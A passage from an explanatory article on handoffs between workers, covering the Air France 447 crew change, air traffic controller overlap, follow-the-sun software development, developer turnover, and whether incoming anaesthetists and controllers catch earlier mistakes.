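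At 02:10:05 ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flying pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. His colleague told him to descend and called for the captain, who returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. This began a second handover, which the crew had less than three minutes to complete. The co-pilots told the captain they had lost control and had tried everything. BEA concludes that the captain could hardly have made a diagnosis without having seen the sequence of events, and that there was no time to question the co-pilots.

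BEA gave the first handover limited weight. Its summary of the accident lists six events, and the change of crew is not one of them. In its analysis, BEA found no deficiency in the transfer of information "whose correction would have changed the course of subsequent events". But it also found that the captain's vagueness added to the flying pilot's stress, and that leadership passed to the more experienced co-pilot without anyone formally transferring command. According to FlightGlobal, BEA said the pilots' poor teamwork might have resulted partly from the lack of clear roles.

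That judgment seems fair. Clearer roles might have led the more experienced pilot to take the controls and keep them, but neither co-pilot ever mentioned the stall warning, so he might not have recovered the aircraft either. The timing of the handover may have mattered more. BEA estimates that waiting until the aircraft had crossed the storm belt would have delayed the captain's rest by only about 15 minutes, and kept him in his seat when the autopilot disconnected. But most other captains at the airline chose the same time to rest, and nobody can know whether this captain would have reacted better.

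### What overlap buys

A written note works well for facts that stay true for a while, such as a radio frequency or a closed runway, but poorly for moving traffic. An aircraft at 480 knots travels 16 miles in the two minutes after a note is written, more than three times the required separation.

Overlap, the time when both controllers are at the position, lets the incoming controller watch the situation change and compare it with what she expected. If she says she would leave an aircraft on its course, the outgoing controller can tell her about the turn he had planned. She can also ask questions that occur to her only after she has started work. If she misses something, the outgoing controller, who knows the traffic, is still there to notice.

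*The Handover-Takeover Process (Operational ATC Positions)* lists common problems that include too little overlap, an outgoing controller in a hurry to leave and an incoming one in a hurry to start. Bailey and colleagues say the outgoing controller generally watches for less than 30 seconds. Of the 24 errors for which they had the best evidence of a faulty relief, three happened within about a minute of the incoming controller taking over, nine within five minutes and 12 within ten. Outgoing controllers could have had a chance to catch more of them by staying longer.

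Five minutes of overlap at the start of each of the 1.4 million stints in 2006 would also have added about 116,000 hours of work across the six centres, roughly 9% more. Even if that had prevented all 14 errors in Bailey's generous estimate, it would have taken about 8,300 hours per error, and most errors are mild. It makes more sense for the outgoing controller to stay longer when a conflict is developing or the traffic is complicated, and to leave promptly when the sector is quiet.

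Overlap also doesn't guarantee a good handoff. The captain of Flight 447 was in the cockpit for the whole briefing, but he didn't take the few seconds needed to tell his crew the two things they most needed from him, his decision about the storms and who was in command.

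## Does software get finished sooner when it is handed round the world each day?

A half-written program can usually wait until morning, unlike a surgical operation or an aircraft in flight. A company that passes it to somebody else overnight chooses to do so because it hopes to finish sooner.

Programmers call this follow-the-sun development. One site works on the software during its own day, then passes it to another site, many time zones away, where people are just starting. Carmel, Dubinsky and Espinosa (2009) write in *Follow the sun software development* that the practice is rare and often misunderstood. It is easy to confuse with ordinary offshore work, in which the main office sends a whole task to a cheaper site and gets it back when it is done. It also resembles round-the-clock support, in which call centres in different countries take turns to answer customers. But a support worker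 can usually take a call without knowing how the last one went, while a follow-the-sun developer has to continue code that a colleague has just left unfinished.

This kind of handoff falls between a break and a complete handover. The outgoing developer comes back the next day, but somebody else has changed the code in the meantime.

### The price of an earlier finish

Suppose a job takes 80 hours and only one person can work on it at a time. One site working eight hours a day needs ten days. If handoffs took no time, two sites would need five days and three sites 3.3. Kroll, Richardson and colleagues (2018) repeat these theoretical savings of 50% and 67% in *Empirical Evidence in Follow the Sun Software Development*, a review of the research. In practice, each shift spends some of its time taking over the work, handing it on and fixing misunderstandings.

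| Hours lost per eight-hour shift | Days with two sites | Days with three sites | Paid hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 80 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 91 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 107 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 128 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 160 |

Two sites that lose one hour a shift do 14 hours of useful work a day. They finish in 5.7 days, and the company pays for 14% more hours than the job needs. If they lose four hours a shift, they do no more in a day than a single site would, so the company pays twice as much to finish on the same date.

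With one hour lost, the company saves 4.3 days for 11 extra paid hours, or under three hours for each day saved. With three hours lost, it saves two days for 48 extra paid hours, or 24 hours for each day saved. Those 48 hours may still be worth paying for if a late release would lose a large customer.

Lower wages at the second site can hide the extra hours. If an hour there costs half as much, the 91 hours cost about the same as 69 hours at home, and the company appears to have saved both time and money. But giving the whole job to the cheaper site would have cost the same as 40 hours at home.

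The table assumes that the work cannot be divided. If it can, two people in the same office might also finish in about five days, and they could ask each other questions, so the comparison with a team in one place matters. Carmel, Espinosa and Dubinsky (2010), in *"Follow the Sun" Workflow in Global Software Development*, argue that follow-the-sun shortens a project only when less coordination within each site and higher personal productivity outweigh the extra coordination between sites.

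Handing software round the world each day adds no working hours if the alternative is a team of the same size. Six developers in one office work 48 hours a day between them, and so do six developers split into pairs on three continents. The divided team finishes first only if it gets more done per hour. It might, because only three pairs of people within its offices may need to consult each other, compared with 15 when all six share an office. But if every developer hands over to a successor, the divided team also has six handoffs a day.

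### Attempts to do it

In their 2009 paper, Carmel and colleagues also describe a first quasi-experiment on the speed of follow-the-sun work, which compared teams without assigning people to them at random. According to Kroll, Hess and colleagues (2011), in *Researching into Follow-the-Sun Software Development*, the follow-the-sun teams finished about 10% sooner than teams in one place, and Carmel and colleagues thought the gain could be larger.

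How good this result is depends on the size of the teams, which Kroll and colleagues do not give. If the teams were the same size, the follow-the-sun teams got about 11% more done per hour, which would be impressive. If the follow-the-sun teams had two sites, each as large as the single one, the 10% saving means that each shift lost about three and a half of its eight hours. An 80-hour job would then have taken nine days and 144 paid hours.

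The same 2011 paper describes several companies' attempts to work this way. In 1997 IBM set up five teams in five countries to do so, but abandoned the daily handoffs because they were too hard to coordinate. A later IBM project merged an American and an Australian group into one team and was a great success. Three other attempts, between the United States and India, failed. The American designers had never worked with the Indian team, and they wrote specifications full of assumptions that were easy to misread. When the code came back wrong and time was short, the Americans often rewrote it themselves, regardless of the budget. Cultural differences and mismatched computer set-ups also contributed to the failures.

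The most detailed account of a commercial project comes from Infosys, an Indian software company. Kroll, Richardson and colleagues (2014) describe the project in an experience report, and Kroll's doctoral thesis, *A Software Process Model for Follow the Sun Development* (2014), gives the figures. Two trainees in Monterrey, two developers with two years' experience in Bangalore and two with at least eight years' experience in Melbourne were supposed to build an application in four weeks. They formed two chains of three, with one person at each site, and Infosys assigned each task to a chain instead of a person. Developers briefed their successors by telephone, using a written template and screen sharing.

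The project took five and a half weeks. In the first two weeks the team worked 432.5 hours instead of the planned 368 and finished 68% of its tasks. Holidays and training interrupted the next two weeks, and a smaller team then completed the remaining work without daily handoffs.

Long telephone calls explain only a small part of the 64.5 extra hours. 25 of the calls averaged 38 minutes instead of the planned 30, which adds only about 13 hours even if four developers joined every call. Some of that time was useful, because the Australian and Indian developers also used the calls to plan their next tasks. One of the main problems was that people elsewhere in the company caused delays and introduced new templates, so the team had to redo work. That would have delayed a team in one office too.

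Other problems did come from the way the team shared the work. Developers started some tasks that nobody finished, because a chain of people was responsible for them instead of one person. The project manager solved this by naming an owner for every task. Accents and slang also made the calls hard to follow, so Infosys asked everyone to speak slowly and plainly.

Kroll observed that the team became more productive with practice, and the figures support this. If the tasks were of similar size, the team spent about 1.7 hours on each planned hour of finished work in the first two weeks and about 1.2 in the next two. Part of the improvement may have come from finishing tasks that were already half done. The project doesn't show whether one office would have been faster, because it was compared only with a plan. Infosys based that plan on ordinary projects at two sites, and the manager who drew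 it up had never managed a project before.

### A fairer comparison at IBM

*The Use of Information Systems in Collocated and Distributed Teams* (Seshasai, Malter and Gupta, 2007) compares two IBM teams over the course of 2004. Each had seven members with similar experience, and they worked on different parts of the same software package under the same manager and deadlines. One team sat together in the United States. The other was split between the United States and India, about ten time zones apart, and passed work back and forth.

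The two teams resolved reported faults at similar speeds, and Seshasai and colleagues judged the quality of their work to be similar too. The divided team cost less because wages in India were lower. It also kept a better record of the reasons for its decisions, since its members had to write more down. But before the deadline for new features, it made 84.1 changes to the code, compared with 14.1 for the team in one place.

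This is evidence that distance need not ruin a project, but it does not show that handing work over around the clock makes it faster. The divided team worked in two shifts and had as much time as the other team to do a similar job. Fewer of its developers worked on each piece of code, which suggests that people mostly kept to their own parts, so there may have been few true handoffs. There was also only one team of each kind, so a difference in talent could have hidden a harm or benefit of dividing the work.

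### Why an unclear instruction can cost a day

*The Impact of Time Separation on Coordination in Global Software Teams* (Espinosa and Carmel, 2004) divides the cost of coordination into communication, clarification, delay and rework. The calls in the Infosys project were a communication cost. The costs of clarification and delay can be far higher when the person who knows the answer is asleep.

Suppose a developer in Bangalore opens a task and finds that the instructions can mean two things, but the colleague in Texas who wrote them has gone home. She can wait and lose her shift on that task, or guess and risk having her colleague undo the work that night. If each site loses an hour of every eight-hour shift to ordinary handoffs, and one shift in four is wasted in this way, the average loss is 2.75 hours per shift. An 80-hour job then takes 7.6 days and 122 paid hours. If three shifts in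 seven are wasted, the two sites finish no sooner than one site would.

Espinosa and Carmel describe how such questions can also multiply by e-mail. The receiver misunderstands a message and asks about it, then misunderstands the reply, and a week goes by. Experienced people stop this early by telephoning, but that works only if both people are awake. At one technology firm, British engineers who liked to start early and Californians who liked to start late shared no working hours. They exchanged one batch of e-mail a day, which slowed some urgent repairs.

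Some overlap between shifts should therefore help, as it does for air traffic controllers. The 2011 paper by Kroll and colleagues describes a computer simulation in which two sites with no overlap took 50% longer than a single site, while three sites with some overlap took 11% less time. This is weak evidence for how much overlap helps, because the result depends on the designers' assumptions about communication and the two cases also differ in the number of sites.

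### Work that survives a nightly handoff

This arithmetic works out best for tasks that raise few questions. Espinosa and Carmel found follow-the-sun effective for small jobs such as fixing bugs and answering technical support calls. A bug report can describe what the program does wrong and what it should do, and the incoming developer can run the program to see whether the fault is still there. In a support centre, most calls end before the shift does, so little unfinished work changes hands. Their finding reflects the informed experience of software workers, gathered through interviews and discussions, and is not a measurement.

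Testing also passes easily between sites. Developers can send a new version to testers at the end of the day and find a list of faults in the morning. This is closer to round-the-clock work than to follow-the-sun, a term Kroll and colleagues reserve for sites working on the same phase of a project. An article on LeadDev, a website for software managers, uses follow-the-sun more loosely, for a project with three teams, one of which, in Asia, finds and labels data. A team has less to reconstruct when it receives a finished data set than when it receives a half-written function.

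Seshasai and colleagues recommend the method for work that has sequential stages with natural breaks between them, such as microchip design. This excludes much early software design, in which people are still deciding what the stages are. The clearest evidence is IBM's failed projects with India, where the trouble started with design documents that the next team could not interpret. Infosys also used the method in 2005, but only in some phases of its projects, sometimes for a single day. Infosys believed success depended heavily on the type of task.

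Some companies have instead chosen partners in nearby time zones. Espinosa and Carmel mention a new firm in Austin, Texas, that began working with a partner in India, 11.5 hours ahead. It found the time difference too hard to manage and moved the work to Colombia, one time zone away.

### Why there are so few documented successes

In 2004 Espinosa and Carmel knew of no company that had regularly succeeded with follow-the-sun work, although many teams had occasionally saved time with it, perhaps once a week. Kroll, Prikladnicki and colleagues (2013) wrote that companies had tried it and given up, and named lack of experience as the main barrier. The Infosys project fits this explanation, since its team was improving when the four weeks ended.

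The research is thin. The 2018 review by Kroll and colleagues covers papers published from 1990 to May 2017 and includes only 32 studies, described in 57 papers. Just five of the papers evaluated a technique that had been put into practice. Most of the others were proposals, theory or accounts of experience.

The definition of follow-the-sun makes failures harder to count. Kroll and colleagues list four conditions, taken from Carmel: the project has at least two sites in different time zones, the sites depend heavily on each other, the aim is to shorten the project, and the project actually becomes shorter. The last condition excludes any project that saves no time, so a count based on this definition would include only successes.

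Companies may also have succeeded without telling researchers. But a method that reliably halved the time it takes to write software would probably have spread in the two decades after IBM's first attempt. The measured gain of about 10% is a more realistic guide, though it comes from work that Carmel and colleagues call exploratory.

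## What happens to software when the people who wrote it leave?

A developer in Bangalore who can't understand a colleague's code can ask him about it and lose a day, but if he has left the company, she may never get an answer. A departure is the most extreme kind of handoff because the outgoing worker doesn't come back and the successor may not start until months later.

When developers leave, the reasons behind their code are often lost. Rigby, Zhu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* that a project loses a departing developer's knowledge of the decisions he made. Suppose he tried a faster way of saving files, found that it destroyed data on one customer's machines, and went back to the slow way. The code contains only the slow way, and his successor may think it is easy to improve.

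Robillard (2021), in *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies and collected 41 situations in which a team lost knowledge when someone left. Some people gave only the minimum notice, while others announced their retirement months ahead. A move within the company can be as bad as a resignation. One developer described teams that handed over their work and were then too busy with the next project to answer questions. The remaining developers have to reverse engineer the code, working out what its author intended from what it does.

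In *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study at a national space research centre, six of ten participants said their teams lost knowledge of past failures because people joined and left so often. Senior engineers were often too busy to write down what they had learned, and the existing documents were scattered over several platforms.

### Do the leavers or the newcomers do the damage?

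When one developer replaces another, the project loses somebody who knew the code, and the newcomer may make mistakes while learning it. If the loss causes most of the damage, managers should focus on keeping people or getting better briefings from them. If the newcomers' mistakes cause most of it, closer supervision would help more.

*Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (Aranda, 2011) reviews a 2010 study by Audris Mockus of a large software project at the telecommunications company Avaya. Recent departures were associated with a higher probability that customers would report defects, but arrivals were not, which Aranda suggests may be because newcomers start with simple tasks. Mockus's measures of organizational change explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was, although the code's technical complexity mattered more. Those measures also include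 other kinds of reorganization, so the 20% is not the effect of departures alone.

Conditions at Avaya may have affected this result. *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* (Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby, 2015), which applied Mockus's model to Google's Chrome browser, notes that layoffs were common at Avaya during his study and that the company was experimenting with outsourcing.

Foucault, Palyart and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, found a different pattern in five open-source projects. They divided each project into modules and compared two six-month periods before a release. Newcomers worked on the project only in the later period, and leavers only in the earlier one. For each module, the researchers counted the lines each group added or deleted, and they measured the number of bug fixes after the release relative to the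 module's size. The table gives 95% intervals for the correlation between these two measures, which can range from −1 to 1. A positive correlation means that modules with more of that group's work tended to need more fixes for their size.

| Project | Modules | Newcomers | Leavers | Developers who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angular.JS | 26 | 0.12 to 0.69 | −0.56 to 0.16 | 0.23 to 0.83 |
| Ansible | 29 | −0.21 to 0.68 | −0.30 to 0.70 | −0.15 to 0.76 |
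| Jenkins | 60 | 0.30 to 0.75 | −0.05 to 0.51 | 0.05 to 0.63 |
| JQuery | 23 | −0.02 to 0.73 | −0.40 to 0.44 | 0.09 to 0.84 |
| Rails | 46 | 0.09 to 0.57 | −0.23 to 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.58 |

The newcomers' interval is entirely above zero in three projects and the leavers' in none. Foucault and colleagues conclude that outside newcomers harm quality. But the interval for developers who stayed is above zero in four projects, so the simplest explanation is that modules need more fixes after anybody does a lot of work on them. The researchers tried to separate the effects with a regression, but it failed, and they say they have no information on who introduced the bugs. The leavers' intervals are also too wide to rule out a moderate effect.

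A larger study at Microsoft doesn't isolate the effect of departures either. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) examined the 3,404 binaries (compiled program files) that made up Windows Vista. It used eight measures of how the company had organized the work on each binary, including the number of engineers who had worked on it and since left Microsoft, to predict which binaries were most likely to fail in the first six months after release. The model found 84% of the failure-prone binaries, and 86% of those it flagged were failure-prone. A model based on how much the code had changed scored 80% and 79%. All eight measures improved the predictions, but the paper does not report how much the departures contributed.

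They also found that an average of 31 engineers worked on each binary that had shipped in an earlier Windows. Only two of the 31 had contributed to the same binary in the previous release, Windows Server 2003, and 14 had no code in any earlier version. So even without resignations, most people working on a given piece of Windows were new to it.

### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", though managers who have lost people or are running late usually want to hire. He reasoned that somebody has to train each newcomer, and that each extra person increases the number of pairs who may need to talk.

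Suppose five programmers have two months of work left and the manager adds three more people. For the first two months the newcomers produce nothing and each takes up half of a colleague's time, so the team does 3.5 person-months of work a month instead of five. After that all eight work, but spend 10% of their time on extra coordination. The project takes 2.4 months instead of two. If six months of work had been left, the larger team would have finished in about 5.2 months. With these invented numbers, adding three people speeds up the project only if the original five have more than about 3.4 months of work left.

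Replacing someone who leaves is worse, because the team spends time on training and ends up no larger. On the same assumptions, the team loses three person-months for each replacement, two while the newcomer learns and one of a colleague's time.

*Does Adding Manpower Also Affect Quality?* (Meneely, Rotella and Williams, 2011) followed a large Cisco networking product over five years and compared the rate at which customers met failures with the growth of the team four to twelve months earlier. Between 244 and 390 people changed the code in each such period, 49 to 118 of them for the first time. Periods with many newcomers preceded better quality, but periods in which the number of newcomers rose from month to month preceded worse quality. Meneely and colleagues think a team can learn to train a constant number of newcomers but struggles when the number keeps rising. They advise a manager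 who needs 12 new developers in three months to hire four a month rather than two, then four, then six.

The link between newcomers and better quality may mean little, since the team generally grew and the product generally improved over the same five years. The finding about accelerating growth is more interesting, but the results depend on the choice of time window. The three team measures together explained 66% of the variation in the failure rate, but only 34% when the window moved two months further back. The study measured quality, not lateness, so it doesn't test Brooks's law itself.

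The outcome of the invented example depends mostly on how long a newcomer takes to become useful, and there are few good measurements of that. *Please do not go* (2024) describes delays, training costs and extra work for the remaining staff after a departure, with output back to normal only when the replacement is fully productive. *Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams* (2022) cites a finding that newcomers need "a considerable amount of time" to understand a project as well as the core developer who left. Neither paper gives a figure in months, and any single figure would probably mislead, because fixing a spelling mistake in a menu takes far less knowledge than redesigning a database.

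### When everyone who knew the code has gone

The truck factor is the smallest number of people who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, before a project was in serious trouble. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) estimated it for 1,932 popular projects on the software-hosting site GitHub. Its algorithm identifies each file's main authors by who created it and who changed it most, then looks for the few people who together are main authors of at least half the files. In 57% of the projects that was one person, and in another 25% it was two.

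Adding even a second main developer makes a project much less likely to lose all its experts at once, if departures are independent. If each developer has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, a project with two has a 4% chance of losing both that year. But people often leave together, for example when a company closes a team.

Avelino and colleagues checked each project once a year to see whether all its main developers had left and whether anyone had replaced them. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study on a much larger and less select group of projects.

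| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932, popular | 36,464, most of them smaller |
| Lost all their main developers at least once | 16% | 90% |
| Of these, found a new main developer | 41% | 27% |
| Survivors, compared with the rest | Younger, with fewer commits | Older, with more commits |

The gap between 16% and 90% is too large for popularity alone to explain, and different definitions probably account for part of it. Avelino and colleagues treat a developer as gone only if somebody else was still changing the code at least a year after that developer's last commit (a recorded change to the code). A project where everyone stopped on the same day therefore doesn't count as having lost its developers. Nourry and colleagues seem to count anyone who made no changes for a year, which would include people whose projects were finished or dead. The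 full title of their paper calls it a myth that losing core developers is a critical issue, which is hard to reconcile with a 27% survival rate unless many of the other projects were finished.

Both studies also count some long breaks as departures. Avelino and colleagues found that 18% of main developers had at some point returned after more than a year without a commit.

Rigby and colleagues measured smaller losses, which are more typical of a company. They called a file abandoned when at least 90% of its owners, the people who had last changed its lines, had left. The Avaya project lost an average of 209 files this way per quarter. Wilson (2021), in *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, explains that they then used a method from banking to estimate how bad a rare quarter could be. They estimated that the project would lose more than 642 files in one quarter out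 of twenty, and that the average loss in those quarters would be 797, or 3.8 times the usual one. A manager who plans for the average will be badly unprepared about once every five years. They also conclude that the truck factor exaggerates the loss, probably because it assumes that the people who know most all leave together.

### Do people leave because the project is in trouble?

Developers may leave a project because it is failing, and counting the defects that follow would then make their departure look more harmful than it was. The Point Cloud Library, one of the projects in Avelino's study, had six main developers. Five made their last commit before May 2014 and the sixth in June 2015, after which activity fell sharply. But the project had received money from a non-profit organization whose website and social media accounts stopped being updated in 2014. If the money ran out, that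 could have caused both the departures and the decline.

Avaya's layoffs raise the same problem, because a company that is cutting staff may also be cutting testing, and the remaining employees may be demoralized or looking for other jobs.

Success can also make it harder to judge the effect of newcomers. In Ansible, outside newcomers were most active in the module of plugins for cloud services. Two of them, employees of the cloud company Rackspace, were writing a plugin for its storage service. A new plugin is likely to need fixes whoever writes it, so its bugs are weak evidence that newcomers do harm.

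Recent work has not settled whether turnover harms code quality. *Free Open Source Communities Sustainability* (2024) links higher turnover to worse results on some measures of code size and complexity but not on others. *Incubation and Beyond* (2025) compares projects that graduated from the Apache Software Foundation's programme for new projects with those it retired. Code quality generally held up better against turnover in the graduates, which the paper attributes to established development practices. That is plausible, but projects graduate partly because they are healthy, so the comparison can't show that good practices protected them.

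A better test would use departures unrelated to the state of the project, such as those caused by sudden illness or death, and compare the code left behind with similar code whose owners stayed. None of these studies does this. It is reasonable to believe that departures do some harm, since developers describe in detail how it happens, but nobody can yet say how much.

### What a successor has besides a note

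Successors who got no briefing could sometimes rely on having already worked on the code. Avelino and colleagues found that a single new main developer rescued 86% of the projects that survived losing all their main developers. In 52% of the surviving projects, all the new main developers had contributed before the old ones left, so a project that lost its main developers had often not lost everyone who knew some of the code.

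The surviving projects also had their complete change history. A note written on someone's last day contains only what they thought worth mentioning, whereas the history records every change with its date, author and usually a short message. A successor puzzled by the slow way of saving files can find out when somebody replaced the fast one. If the team reviewed each other's changes, the discussion may also explain why. Reviews also mean that at least one other person has read the code. Wilson recommends reviews and pair programming for spreading knowledge before anyone leaves.

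Automated tests go further, because they work even if the successor never looks for a reason. If the departed developer had written a test that saved a file under the conditions that destroyed the customer's data, the test would fail as soon as somebody brought back the fast method. But a test protects only against problems that somebody foresaw or had already run into. Four of the 27 successors who answered Avelino's question about barriers mentioned the need to keep new versions compatible with old ones without introducing bugs.

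When Avelino and colleagues asked what had helped, respondents credited people more often than any single tool. Twelve of 29 named friendly and active owners or members, while four mentioned well-known engineering principles and two mentioned automated building and testing. Some respondents therefore had someone to ask, so their handoff was less extreme than "abandoned" suggests. Rigby and colleagues tried to identify such people in advance from records of who had worked on related files. Their method identified the right successor 48% of the time at Avaya and 34% at Chrome, and they estimate that having successors ready could cut the risk of loss by up to 15%.

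Five of the successors had the information and were willing to take responsibility, but had trouble getting permission to change the main copy of the code, in some cases because the owner had disappeared.

Avelino and colleagues surveyed only people who had succeeded in taking over a project. Those who tried and gave up may also have found friendly owners and a full history, so the answers do not show whether either of these helped people succeed.

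## Can a change of hands improve the work?

A developer who takes over someone else's code has to work out what each part does, and may find a bug that the author had stopped noticing. Hospital patients may benefit in the same way. O'Leary and colleagues thought this "second look" could cancel out the harm from lost information. If incoming workers often find mistakes, some handoffs are worth having even when nobody is tired.

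### Why the first worker misses the mistake

The argument that a new worker can catch errors the previous one missed starts from the idea that people have trouble seeing when their own judgements are wrong. Safety researchers call it a fixation error when someone fails to revise their view of a situation as evidence against it builds up. A doctor who has settled on a diagnosis has usually based other decisions on it, so changing her mind means admitting that those may be wrong too.

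Slow changes are also easy to miss. If a patient's blood pressure falls from 125 to 95 over an hour, the anaesthetist sees a drop of two or three points every five minutes, which hardly looks like a change. The anaesthetist who takes over sees 95 and asks why it is so low.

A handoff forces an unplanned review of the work. The outgoing worker has to explain the job aloud, which may show her a gap in her reasoning. The incoming worker has a strong reason to ask questions, because he will have to deal with any mistake he misses.

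A newcomer can catch a mistake only if it leaves a trace, such as low blood pressure. He can't see an allergy that nobody wrote down.

### What relief anaesthetists found

Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues were the first to count errors discovered through a change of hands, in a 1982 study of more than 1,000 critical incidents in anaesthesia (roughly, errors and equipment failures that could have harmed a patient). According to Agarwala and Lane-Fall's *The Evidence Base for Optimal Conduct of Handoffs* (2017), 96 of the incidents involved one anaesthetist relieving another. In 28 of them, the newcomer's arrival led to the discovery of an error or another lapse in care. In ten, the relief helped cause the incident. The other 58 apparently fit neither description.

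An anaesthetist taking over might notice that the patient's blood pressure is falling, or that the vaporizer, which adds anaesthetic to the gas the patient breathes, is empty. According to PSNet's *tacit handover overt mishap*, the errors that followed poor handoffs included wrong drugs or doses and a switch to a technique that was unsafe for the patient. Anaesthetists at the time were expected to stay for the whole operation, as surgeons did, so the finding that relief could help was more surprising than it would be now.

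A gap of 28 to ten is unlikely to be due to chance, but the method probably favoured discoveries. When a replacement finds an empty vaporizer, both people know at once who found it. When he gives the wrong dose an hour later because of something he never heard, he may not connect the mistake with the briefing. If he accepts his colleague's mistake and nobody ever notices it, it isn't counted. Some discoveries must be missing too, because a replacement may correct a small lapse and say nothing.

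The count also gives every incident the same weight. If each harmful relief did about three times as much damage as each helpful one prevented, the benefits and harms would cancel out. Nobody counted the reliefs after which nothing happened, so we can't tell from the figures how often a relief uncovers an error.

In preliminary results from a second hospital, Cooper's team had found that staff exchanges caused as many incidents as they uncovered. The team suspected that the results differed from the first hospital's because the two hospitals transferred responsibility differently. In 1989 Cooper concluded that "relief is probably better than no relief", but that an unsafe relief is probably worse than none. He suggested a checklist printed on the back of a clipboard, but had not tested it.

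### What a break might do

A short break brings in a second anaesthetist with little risk of losing information, because the first one comes back. Terekhov's *Intraoperative Care Transitions Are Not Associated with Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* is the largest study of breaks, and it also examined handovers. The table gives odds ratios for death or a major complication, and the figures for breaks come from Zou and colleagues. A ratio below 1 means fewer bad outcomes.

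| | Operations | With a break | Per extra handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| In hospital | 140,754 | 0.933 (0.890–0.977) | 0.957 (0.895–1.022) |
| Within 30 days | 8,404 | 0.855 (0.760–0.962) | 0.868 (0.718–1.049) |

If 10% of patients would otherwise have had a bad outcome in hospital, an odds ratio of 0.933 would reduce that to 9.4%, or one fewer bad outcome for about every 165 patients.

The study gives stronger evidence that neither breaks nor handovers did much harm at this hospital than that one is better than the other. Only the intervals for breaks stay below 1, but the two estimates in each row are close, and chance could easily explain the gap between them.

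Rest may explain the result for breaks, since an anaesthetist may pay closer attention after ten minutes away from the monitors. The colleague who stood in may also have found mistakes, as in Cooper's study. If so, anaesthetic records should show more corrections in the minutes after the colleague arrives. Any improvement due to rest should come after the first anaesthetist returns.

Confounding could also explain it, if anaesthetists take breaks mainly when operations are going well. However, *Checklist for intraoperative handoffs* describes a rule that anaesthetists learn early, never to refuse a break. If they follow it, whoever offers the breaks decides when they happen, and that person may still go first to the operations that are going well. Agarwala and Lane-Fall also point out that a department able to give breaks may simply have enough staff to help in a crisis.

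A weak hidden factor could explain the association. The E-value is about 1.35, calculated from the inverse of the ratio (1/0.933, or 1.07) because the result is protective. The association could disappear if smooth operations were 1.35 times as common among patients whose anaesthetist had a break, and the risk of harm were 1.35 times as high in operations that did not go smoothly. For the end of the interval nearest to no effect, the E-value is only 1.18. The HandiCAP trial avoided this problem by assigning handovers at random, but it tested complete handovers, not breaks.

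### Questions that look for errors

Control rooms provide some evidence of how incoming workers find mistakes. *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (Patterson, Roth and colleagues, 2004) used observations from space shuttle mission control in Texas, two Canadian nuclear power plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. The researchers looked for 21 strategies that might make a handoff safer and found 19 of them in at least one place. Nobody repeated the briefing back, as I-PASS requires, or covered the topics in a fixed order.

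In 16 handoffs at NASA mission control, incoming staff asked 75 questions. Eight, such as "Do you know that for sure?", were meant to detect errors. The rest raised new topics, asked for details or checked understanding. Incoming staff therefore mostly tried to learn the outgoing controller's view and only occasionally challenged it. An ordinary request for details can also expose a mistake, though, and the figures don't include how many mistakes either kind of question found.

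Incoming workers in all four places also looked at the system for themselves. Nuclear operators "walked the board", going along the control panels to check displays and alarms. Most incoming staff read the recent log entries before the briefing. An operator who has seen a high temperature on the panel will notice if the briefing leaves it out.

Mission control had more ways to catch a mistake than the other three. The outgoing and incoming controllers worked side by side for an hour, and colleagues could hear the briefing on the audio system and correct it. The incoming mechanical systems controller also heard from three supporting staff before he briefed the flight director. Patterson and colleagues did not measure whether any of these strategies worked, and they relied on notes that observers had taken for other purposes.

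They also note that hospitals have no display that shows a patient's whole situation at a glance, so the briefing has to convey more. On some wards, outgoing nurses taped their reports for the incoming nurses, who could not ask about anything they doubted.

Some emergency departments treat the shift change as a chance to catch errors. At George Washington University Hospital in Washington, the outgoing doctor reviews every patient with the incoming one, who asks what explains any abnormal laboratory results, which tests are outstanding and what the plan is for each possible result. In Relias Media's *Change of shift high risk for patients in the ED*, the head of the department calls the shift change "an opportunity rather than a risk". He is judging his own department, however, and gives no count of the errors his doctors catch.

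### How a confident briefing passes a mistake on

In every handoff observed in mission control, the outgoing staff explained their position on possible changes of plan. In one case, they thought the crew should turn off a power unit with a hydraulic leak during the return to Earth. Because the incoming controller knew this, he could defend the recommendation if somebody reopened the question. But if the recommendation had been wrong, he would have been ready to defend someone else's mistake.

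A structured protocol can have the same effect. I-PASS requires the night doctor to repeat the diagnosis aloud, and repeating a wrong one may make the doctor surer of it. It helps if the outgoing doctor separates what she saw from what she concluded. "He has a fever and a shadow on his X-ray, and I think it's pneumonia" makes it easier for the night doctor to question the diagnosis than "he has pneumonia" does.

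Mistakes also become more convincing as they pass from worker to worker. Suppose three doctors each have a 10% chance of getting a diagnosis wrong. If they examine the patient independently, all three will be wrong about one time in 1,000. If the second and third copy the first, all three will be wrong one time in ten, and a fourth doctor who reads the notes will see three colleagues in agreement.

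Written errors are particularly hard to stop. In 1995 surgeons in Tampa, Florida, amputated the wrong leg of a patient named Willie King. A clerk had entered the wrong leg for surgery, and one nurse handed over to another without mentioning the error. The wrong entry stayed in the records, but a warning about it depended on someone remembering to give it.

### Looking before listening

Incoming workers who check everything themselves will sometimes reject a correct judgement. In the invented example below, 1,000 jobs change hands and the outgoing worker has misjudged 100 of them. An incoming worker who examines the evidence notices 60% of the mistakes but also wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 correct judgements. The last row assumes that talking to the outgoing worker before changing anything prevents four-fifths of these wrong rejections, but also one in six of the good corrections.

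| What the incoming worker does | Mistakes corrected | Correct judgements spoiled | Wrong afterwards |
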